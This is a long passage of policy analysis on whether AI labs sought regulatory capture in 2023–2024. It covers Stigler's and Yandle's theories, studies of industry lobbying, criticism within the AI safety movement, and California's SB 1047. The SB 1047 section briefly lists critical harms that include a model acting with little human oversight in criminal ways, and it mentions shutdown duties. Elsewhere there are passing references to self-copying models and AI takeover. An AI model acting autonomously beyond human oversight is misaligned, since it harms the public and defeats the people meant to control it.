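The small firm will probably close. But the large firm also loses $10 million, so it has no reason to want the licence unless it gets something back. At a 20 per cent margin, it would need $50 million in new sales to recover the cost, which means taking every customer from three such rivals. Or it could raise its prices by about 1 per cent once the rivals had gone, if its own customers stayed. The large firm's motive therefore depends on what happens to the market afterwards, but critics who make this argument usually discuss only the harm to the small firm.

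A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little more on compliance while competitors have to catch up. If the large firm in the example already spends $10 million a year on testing, a law requiring the same testing costs it nothing extra. This version of the charge fits the frontier labs better, because they were already testing their models for some dangers in 2023. It also implies that the labs would resist any rule stricter than their existing practices, so the same company could seek both to raise barriers against small rivals and to weaken the rules on itself.

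The size of the barrier also depends on a newcomer's other costs. A $10 million licence adds 1 per cent to the cost of the billion-dollar training run that one of the same interviewees mentioned. Crombie and Nicastro thought that the capital needed to build a model makes entry difficult and that capture makes it "virtually impossible". The cost of a licence could hardly have that effect, but a refusal could, since an agency that grants licences can also delay or deny them. The harm to competition would then depend mostly on how fairly the agency decides.

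Open-source developers also worried that licensing could shut them out whatever their size. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, listed safeguards that a system for governing frontier AI might encourage. He noted that developers who publish their models often cannot monitor how people use them. They cannot guarantee some of the other safeguards either, because anyone who has the weights can remove the protections, frequently with very little computing power. A licence that required such safeguards would therefore stop even a rich open developer such as Meta, and would favour companies that keep their weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If publishing a particular model really would help someone make a biological weapon, the rule would serve the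 public even though OpenAI gained from it. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

Ball also states the third step well. In complex technical fields, he wrote, regulators know so much less than the firms they oversee that it is hard for them not to defer. This can grow out of ordinary contact between officials and companies, without any corruption. The former congressional staffer compared it to arguing with the military about strategy. The military has all the statistics, so anyone who argues on its terms feels they are losing.

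*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted every source they cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper concluded that public comments alone give little sign of information capture, in which firms gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. However, companies can also make their case in private meetings, and the amount of evidence in a comment is a poor guide to its influence. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules.

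Even if an AI agency did defer to outsiders, those outsiders might not be the labs. Ball expected lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens to lobby a central regulator too. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their own work. Ball saw this as a reason to avoid a central regulator altogether, but it is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI could have counted on controlling one.

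On the fourth step, Crombie and Nicastro inferred OpenAI's motive from its incentives. They complained that Altman spoke in generalities and should have stated any concerns plainly, but he had named several at the hearing, including self-copying models and new biological agents. Their inference would also count against any company that supports a rule it can afford, even one that supports the rule because it is needed. The incentive is a good reason to examine a company's proposal closely, but it cannot show why the company made it.

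### Stigler, Yandle and the bootleggers

These arguments are much older than the AI industry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the 1971 article behind the idea of barrier-raising capture, George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate only to serve the public by correcting market failures. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese write that he treated regulation as a product that firms acquire from government to serve their private interests and to create barriers against potential competitors. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to Carrigan and Coglianese, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate him with it.

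An article in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and political economy, lists five weaknesses in Stigler's paper as well as its strengths. The first weakness is that he overclaims by writing "as a rule". Peltzman also defends a less absolute version of the theory, and Stigler himself acknowledged that some rules are plainly onerous for the industry they cover. His theory gives people a reason to ask who benefits from a licensing scheme, but they still have to answer that for each one.

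Stigler's account leaves open why the public puts up with rules that benefit an industry. Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested an answer in 1983. He had come to think that companies often want the protection that regulation can provide. His examples in *Bootleggers and Baptists* include airline executives who missed uniform fares and London weavers who won a rule about cloth in Magna Carta. He wrote that a well-made regulation can serve many anticompetitive goals while "giving the citizenry the impression" that its only purpose is the public interest (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

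His title refers to American laws against selling alcohol, both Prohibition and the "blue laws" that restrict trade on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they believed drinking was wrong. A review of a later book on the theory, written for the Independent Institute, explains that bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not have to meet or like each other. Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* gives the strict form of the theory, which is that a regulation needs the support of both groups to emerge and endure.

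Applied to AI in 2023, the theory would make the safety advocates the Baptists and the labs the bootleggers. Advocates would supply the moral case for licensing, and OpenAI would profit. The comparison works best in showing that the advocates' sincerity does not answer the charge. The Baptists were sincere too, and the bootleggers benefited all the more from it. A licensing requirement that a safety group calls for in good faith can still protect OpenAI from competition.

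The comparison fits less well elsewhere. Bootleggers kept quiet about their interest in the law and went on breaking it, whereas Altman publicly asked for licensing that OpenAI would have had to obey. The lab chiefs also made the moral argument themselves by signing the statement on extinction, so they needed the advocates mainly as witnesses who did not work for an AI company. Someone in Altman's position could also be sincere and still stand to profit, and such a person has no obvious place in Yandle's two groups.

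The theory also cannot settle whether the Baptists were right. A law that closes bars on Sunday may reduce drunkenness even though it enriches bootleggers, and a licence may prevent a disaster even though it enriches OpenAI. The theory does give campaigners a reason to read each clause of a proposal and ask who gains from it. Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Licensing had both kinds of supporter in 2023 and still made no progress in Congress. That does not refute Yandle, who held that both groups are necessary but not that they are sufficient.

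### The complaint about present products

Accountability critics doubted that OpenAI would get its licence, or that it much wanted one soon. Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert whom Rowe quoted, wrote on the day of the hearing that Altman wanted a new agency because it "buys him lots of time to pretend they're unregulated". Laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination already applied to ChatGPT, as they do to other products. A debate about a proposed agency could make it seem that no one yet had authority over the company.

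Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said of OpenAI's requests for regulation that "there's always a qualifier," such as a call to regulate artificial general intelligence or models above a particular threshold, which leaves out everything the company already sells. She said technology companies know that regulation is probably coming, so they support certain measures to head off bolder ones. The institute had just asked lawmakers, in a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance", to act without relying on the companies' goodwill.

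West was right about the wording. The licences Altman proposed, the model-specific White House pledges and the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model were all written for systems more powerful than those then on sale. They would have given almost no help to anyone harmed in 2023 by a chatbot's false accusation or dangerous medical advice.

There is an innocent explanation for the qualifier. Someone who mainly fears a model that can design a pathogen will want to regulate the models that might do it, and GPT-4 was probably not one of them. Many safety advocates with no stake in OpenAI wanted the same threshold for that reason. The accountability charge therefore also needs evidence that supporting rules on future models reduced the pressure for rules on present ones. That is plausible, because Congress has limited time and any single bill can satisfy the demand to do something,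 but West's remarks about OpenAI's phrasing do not show that this happened.

Other companies' positions were open to the same suspicion. IBM had asked the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI, which would have covered products already on sale. Some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues saw the push to regulate uses as an industry tactic too, because it moves the legal duties from the companies that build general-purpose models to the companies that use them. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, said that developers respond to military or police uses of their models by claiming that these have nothing to do with them. Since either proposal can be read as an attempt to escape the other kind of rule, a company's choice between them is weaker evidence of its motives than what it does about rules that cover its current business.

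Yandle's theory fits this charge poorly because it explains existing rules, while West worried that rules would never come. In her version, the safety advocates would be making delay look acceptable. If a group welcomed the White House pledges and Congress then did nothing, the group would have helped the companies even though no rule had protected them from competition.

### The exemption for smaller firms

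Altman asked Congress to spare smaller companies and open-source projects from regulation, which is the obvious reply to the claim that OpenAI was trying to shut out competitors. A company that wanted to crush small rivals with the fixed costs of compliance would be foolish to ask for their exemption.

The reply is strong against the simple version of the charge, but an exemption only moves the barrier to the threshold. Suppose the licence in the earlier example applies only to firms with sales above $100 million. The small firm now pays nothing and keeps its $4 million profit. A firm with sales of $95 million earns $19 million. If it grows to $105 million, it must buy the licence, and its profit falls to $11 million. It would need sales of $145 million to get back to $19 million. The law would leave start-ups alone but still discourage the few companies large enough to challenge the leaders,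 the rivals OpenAI had most reason to fear.

Computing-power thresholds for licences also go out of date. As Ball observed, a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Altman had suggested that the government adjust the threshold as training methods became more efficient, but he and the senators did not settle whether it should rise or fall. His promises to target danger and to spare small developers will eventually conflict. To keep covering every model that can do a certain dangerous thing, the threshold has to fall as training improves, and the law then reaches smaller and smaller developers. Raising it to burden only the leaders would exempt models as dangerous as those at the old frontier.

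Rachel Leach's study of the Senate's AI hearings, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), treats Altman's request about small companies as rhetoric that appeals to the American dream of the small business succeeding in a free market. Leach found this appeal especially contradictory in an industry whose largest companies buy up start-ups or hire away their staff. Altman's defenders can cite the same request as evidence that he was not seeking protection. The request cannot settle the matter, because he would have used the same words whether or not he was sincere.

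The technology industry's past behaviour is another reason to doubt the charge. Ball wrote that the industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. His judgement carries some weight because he opposes a central AI regulator, and the opposite claim would have helped his case. But he supported it only briefly, citing a law review article in which Lina Khan argued that Amazon grew by finding ways round existing antitrust law. He took this as typical of large technology firms, which he said have exploited the rules already in place and seldom sought new ones. That record comes mostly from companies that sold advertising, software and retail services under light regulation, and the frontier labs might behave differently.

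A think-tank executive interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought AI companies were not trying to use regulation to shield themselves from competitors, because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. This was an opinion about early 2024, and a company with large profits to protect could decide differently.

The people who made the accusation also had interests at stake. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some of them, and cited statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and by Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Meta publishes its models and would have had more to lose from a licensing requirement than a company that keeps its weights private. These interests don't make LeCun or Altman wrong, but a senator who discounted Altman's testimony for self-interest would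 have had to discount much of the criticism too.

### What the research has found

In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues showed experts a table of ways companies can influence AI policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and options that policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Thirteen interviewees named advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, and ten named the influence of company money and computing power on universities. Nine named companies' control of information about their own systems.

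The 15 interviews support West more than Crombie and Nicastro. The experts' examples of agenda-setting included claims that regulation would let China win an AI race. They also included the White House commitments and Anthropic's safety policy, which some thought would become the starting point for any law. Most of those interviewed feared weak rules or none, so they saw agenda-setting chiefly as a way to get a mild law. Wei and colleagues added that such influence is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

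The counts are only a rough guide. The interviewees chose from a list the researchers gave them, which probably raised the number who mentioned each item, and the researchers did not select them at random. The researchers asked only about harmful influence by companies, so the study cannot compare the labs' influence over the agenda with that of safety advocates, who were also trying to set it. Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured, and this finding deserves as much attention as the 15 because it came from people worried about industry influence.

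Leach examined agenda-setting more closely in the six hearings on the oversight of AI that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She coded short passages and grouped them into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly made three assumptions, which senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values. Leach argued that these beliefs made stricter rules look impossible or unpatriotic.

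Leach's best evidence is that senators sometimes repeated a claim without its qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Her other examples are weaker. She quoted William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally. Senators may have held many of these beliefs before any executive testified.

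Leach also wrote that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses. She labels eight of them simply as tech industry and five more, including Marcus and Bengio, as having a partial or past connection to it. Industry therefore accounted for between eight and thirteen witnesses, which is a large share but not the overwhelming one she describes. She wrote that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI's development or limit the companies' power. But each had publicly supported a licence that an agency could withdraw, which would have done both. Her study shows which ideas were common in the hearings, but it cannot show that the companies introduced them, because it had no comparison group, such as hearings without executives.

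The broadest of these studies, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hype and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. The researchers labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits, sampled from 181 that the researchers judged relevant.

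Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. The results depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

An instance is a label that two researchers agreed to give an article. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then resolved their disagreements together and dropped the labels they could not agree on. For example, only one of them had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government. They decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

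The list is also broad. It includes companies that break copyright or privacy law under "disregard existing laws", one of the most common mechanisms, although a company can break a law without influencing the people who write it. The 249 instances are therefore not a count of captured policies, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what their method can support.

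Their results still help in judging between the two charges. They identified 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify capture, and at least one appeared in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the 11 was a request for strict rules, and the closest was the case for voluntary self-regulation. This suggests that the industry influence reported in the news was mostly resistance to regulation. But the Reuters sample begins in October 2023, after Altman's testimony and the White House pledges, so it is not evidence of what the labs wanted at the time.

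None of the three studies found much sign of companies seeking barriers to entry. This is only modest evidence against the barrier charge, because their methods were better suited to detecting pressure for weak rules and Congress had largely stopped seriously discussing licensing by the time of the later material. Wei and colleagues also warned that accusations of capture can do harm while rules are still being debated. They cited a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of the city's taxi and ride-hire trade.

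## Criticism from within the AI safety movement

Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI think their own movement misjudged the companies building it. They argue that even if Altman's calls for regulation in 2023 were sincere, a company racing to build more capable models was always likely to resist a law that slowed it down, and that safety groups lost some of their independence by trying to stay on good terms with the labs. They also think the movement spent too much of its money and talent on research and contacts in Washington, and too little on persuading the public.

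### The hope that labs would back a law

The plainest admission of error is a comment on a LessWrong post from August 2024, *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. In the post, the journalist Garrison Lovely told LessWrong's readers that the industry was the main obstacle to the rules they wanted. Lovely had just written an article for The Nation (2024) about the industry's reaction to SB 1047, the California safety bill.

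One reader, recalling conversations in 2022 and early 2023, replied that they had "genuinely bought the idea" that if governments became worried about AI, some companies would support common-sense regulation, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which had acknowledged the risks. The reader thought this view was fairly common in AI safety circles and was one reason people gave for supporting those three companies, but wrote that it had "not aged well".

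This is one person's recollection, written after the industry had turned against SB 1047. It is good evidence of the commenter's own beliefs, since few people invent a story in which they were naive, but weaker evidence of how many others shared them. It is at least consistent with the fact that safety groups did not say publicly in 2023 how they would pass a law over the labs' opposition.

Lovely thought the outcome was predictable, and that "you don't have to be a Marxist" to see why. The companies had been able to write their own rules, with no punishment for breaking them, and expected to make more money if that continued. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (a different group from the Center for AI Safety), explained the incentive more fully in a series of posts in 2025. When a company releases a model before testing it properly, its executives get a large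 share of the profits and glory, while the public bears most of any harm. He compared this to cars without seat belts and children's pyjamas that catch fire. He knew such cases well from his work as a product safety litigator, according to the Center for AI Policy's staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*.

A lab that wants to test carefully but fears losing ground has a reason to support a law that makes its rivals test too. Fortune's *It's not just A.I. companies begging for more regulation* (2023) made this point eight days after Altman's hearing. The writer thought the companies also wanted to reassure a distrustful public and avoid a harsher law later, but believed that AI leaders were sincerely worried. The hope that labs would back a law was therefore shared outside the safety movement.

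To explain which rules a lab would accept, Lovely wrote that a licensing regime might help established companies, but that no company wants more legal liability. This fits Altman's testimony, which was detailed on licences and vague on liability. The labs' incentives made support for a strict law unlikely but did not rule out support for a lighter one. Anthropic backed a lighter California bill, SB 53, in 2025, according to the LessWrong post *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025).

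Advocates could have seen this more easily in mid-2023 than a few years earlier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, who remembered that people there could still do research with no commercial use while the commercial side was starting up. But by the time Altman testified, the Center for AI Safety had already described Anthropic's turn towards products and the effect of competition on safety.

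### Staying on good terms

In late 2023, two people from the movement, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ, discussed its reticence at length in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue on LessWrong. Habryka helps to run the site. OliviaJ had moved to Washington to work on policy after about half a year at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture had just published a post accusing many people in the field of lying about how worried they were.

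Habryka recalled that for about five years, the people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in urging others to talk less about existential risk in public and to stay out of the media, for fear that the movement would look like clowns. He attributed this partly to a strategy of keeping "social capital" with the AI companies and people in government.

By Habryka's account, the advice lost influence after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent backer of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. People then began to speak openly in the letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction and several articles, and Habryka credited this openness with moving policy. He guessed that they could have spoken out at least a year earlier.

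The dialogue is better evidence of reticence than of deference to the labs, because most of its examples concern officials and journalists. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and was often tempted to talk about terrorists and bioweapons instead because they were easier to explain. Habryka complained that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny may have been evading the question, but he may also not have known.

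In the dialogue, Habryka said that Conjecture had tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with OpenAI harder. He reproduced an email of 2 April 2023 in which he had described this, so the accusation at least predates the quarrel over Conjecture's post. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different version from Conjecture. If Habryka's version is right, Conjecture tried to protect its relations with OpenAI before it attacked others for their silence.

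According to a comment on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigning for a pause because it might jeopardise their influence with the labs. The commenter linked to her post on Twitter but offered no other evidence, such as a funder's emails or grant records, that could confirm the claim.

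A critic of the labs reported the opposite experience. In a reply to Akash on *Akash's Shortform*, the person behind AI Lab Watch, a project that evaluates the companies, wrote that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about it. The critic admitted that people with a low opinion of the project might not have said so, but was "pretty sure" that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, likes good criticism of the labs. These are also recollections, and both accounts could be accurate. A funder might welcome a careful evaluation of a lab's safety practices and still refuse to pay for a campaign to stop its work.

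### Shared funders, staff and friends

The financial ties are much better documented. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a LessWrong post that lists the press coverage of the subject, calls Open Philanthropy the primary financial backer of both AI safety and effective altruism. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the report for Fortune's readers:

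- Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's closest colleagues on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue.
- So did Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and had since unveiled a plan for licensing. His fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress.
- Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in drafting AI rules.

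A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows working in government, so the complaint was about conflicts of interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that trained and placed the fellows, got its initial funding from Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* added that some fellows had worked on policy that mattered to effective altruists.

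These reports show who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow changed a bill to suit a lab. The critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules on current products, whereas within the movement, Habryka feared that secrecy would eventually destroy the public's trust.

Levine, who answered Politico for Open Philanthropy, wrote that rules on frontier models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller ones. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post complained that Politico had printed this reply without any argument for it. Who would benefit depends largely on where the threshold for regulation falls and whether it moves, and neither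 man settled those questions.

Other replies on the forum were mixed. Several people accused Politico and other outlets of writing about the movement in bad faith or without basic research. One commenter thought it "very reasonable" to raise Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and marriage ties, but guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that the risks would look ordinary compared with those of other companies and foundations that try to influence Congress. Habryka and OliviaJ were glad that Politico had published. OliviaJ listed the stigmas attached to effective altruism and wrote "fair enough" next to conflicts of interest with OpenAI and Anthropic.

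The evidence on friendships comes almost entirely from people's memories. OliviaJ said that a few people in AI governance, outside Washington and not central to the field, had asked for help playing down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other. Habryka had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that people recruited one another into policy jobs and asked each other to keep quiet about how close they were. He knew of this only secondhand, but he pointed out that concealment would also hide the problems it caused.

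People also moved between the movement and the labs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, criticised 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The post argued that its staff should have been tracking OpenAI's careless releases and the race between the labs, and should have warned applicants. The post gave little credit to the standard case for working at the labs, which is that a lab with no one worried about safety would probably behave worse.

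### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had about three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He thought the ratio was backwards. Research helps when people do not understand a problem, but he thought they already understood this one well enough. In his view, AI companies have bad incentives, and only political pressure can change them. He estimated that the average congressional staffer has perhaps 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a good paper will not reach Congress unless someone takes it there.

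His series answered three reasons for waiting: nobody yet knew which policies would help, the movement had not learned how to campaign, and it had too few senior politicians. On the first, he argued that some measures were plainly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to check with at least one other party before releasing a billion-dollar model. That party could be an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a safety researcher with legal whistleblower protection. He was also confident that campaigning for such policies would make them more likely to pass, and thought the movement could recruit effective advocates with willpower, flexibility and funding.

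*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post, puts the ratio at about 3.6 to 1. It blames a culture in which research brings more status than advocacy, many organisations censor themselves, and funders treat repetition as waste. It also notes that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI mentions "takeover", and that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly mention existential risk. Searching for one word is a crude way to measure what people fear. Both ratios are estimates by people who want money moved to advocacy, and depend on who counts as a researcher, but their similarity suggests that the imbalance is real.

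Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign by the group ControlAI against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argued that most ordinary people and policymakers had never heard of the risk that AI could cause human extinction, while policy organisations behaved as if the hard part was persuading them. He said this was why those organisations cared so much about looking respectable.

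A reader of Green-Lowe's series gave the best reason for the movement's priorities. The reader argued that safe AI is easier to sell than unsafe AI, so labs will probably adopt good safety techniques once someone invents them, and that inventing them may work better than trying to out-lobby an industry that is raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe did not object to technical research, only to policy papers, which depend on other people to get their ideas into law. The reader ended up agreeing with him.

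Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 figure. Lovely also cites OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending and reported roughly $94 million of lobbying on AI in the first quarter of 2023 alone, although such totals probably include the same companies' lobbying on other subjects. A movement that could not match that spending had good reason to seek public support, which is harder to buy, but it also had reason to doubt that a campaign would win.

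A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* offered an explanation besides deference for the shortage of advocates. The commenter blamed a lack of advanced training and named Horizon as one of the few places that offered it. Open Philanthropy did pay for some advocacy. One of its staff wrote that it had funded policy work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond because both were good at explaining ideas to the people who mattered. The staff member also thought that some advocacy was worth doing but that the foundation should not fund all of it. Grants like those to Hammond and the institute paid for experts to talk to officials, while critics such as Alfour wanted advocates to talk to the public.

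### Whether a public campaign was possible

Defenders of the movement reply that in early 2023 there was no mass campaign to join. ChatGPT was a few months old, and a blanket pause had little support in Congress. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have warned loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash that people feared. Habryka countered that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had drawn attention to the subject in 2015, but he also took seriously the possibility that everything had depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4. He conceded that the movement might need both insiders and outsiders, and might have struck a decent balance between them.

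Events in the spring of 2023 partly support each side. The pause letter drew wide attention without the lab chiefs' signatures, so campaigners could already reach the public on their own. But the extinction statement, which Habryka counted among the successes of speaking openly, probably got much of its coverage because lab chiefs signed it, and they would not have done so if campaigners had broken with the labs.

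There is less evidence that access produced results. Horizon's fellows reached the offices that were writing AI policy, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, and the figure measures the fellows' careers rather than their effect on policy. Congress passed no binding safety law for frontier models, though nobody can say how a campaign without the fellows would have done.

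The movement had possible allies other than the labs. Civil-rights and consumer groups wanted enforceable rules in 2023 and had long fought companies. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the safety community, argues that the two camps were bickering while the technology industry pushed for no rules. Lovely had made much the same case. An alliance would have been difficult, since Venkatasubramanian and others thought the safety groups were distracting Congress from present harms. But by 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was working on SB 1047 with Encode Justice, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, told Lovely that advocates should reject the "false choice" between short-term and long-term risks.

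## The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have placed legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models and let the state sue those who broke them. Labs that had called for regulation in 2023 now had to say whether they would accept the bill.

SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm), the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive non-profit Economic Security California Action. No AI company sponsored it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill, bases its account mostly on anonymous sources on the supporters' side. By that account, Wiener got the idea partly at gatherings in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. Economic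 Security California Action wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others without big investors, and the bill combined this with what the safety groups wanted.

### What the bill required

Legislators amended the bill ten times. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Anyone who adapted another developer's covered model took on the same duties only if the extra training was also very large and cost more than $10 million. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described covered models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist. Like the White House pledges, the bill therefore did not cover products already on sale.

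The main duties on a developer were these:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. This was a plan for testing the model and managing its risks, and the developer had to publish it with trade secrets and sensitive details removed.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it.
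3. From 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and then $60 million, excluding damages.

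The bill would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have protected developers' employees from retaliation for taking safety concerns to the attorney general. According to LAist, the Assembly strengthened the whistleblower section in June, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter about the dangers of speaking out.

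SB 1047 was milder than the licensing regime Altman had described to the Senate. Under Wiener's bill, a developer did not need permission and judged for itself whether a model was safe, although an auditor would check its work and the state could sue. But the bill also made the developer legally liable for that judgement, and Altman had been vague about liability.

### Google and Meta

Business groups opposed the bill well before any frontier lab did. On 26 March a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately. The coalition also objected to the draft's requirement that developers make a "positive safety determination" before they began training. The Senate still passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill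 1047*.

Google and Meta wrote to California officials in June. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI policy, told Assembly members and the governor's administration that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks, as Politico reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Google also claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

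Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, complained to Wiener of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes an open letter in which the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, made a similar case. Once outsiders have downloaded an open source model, its developer has little control over what they do with it.

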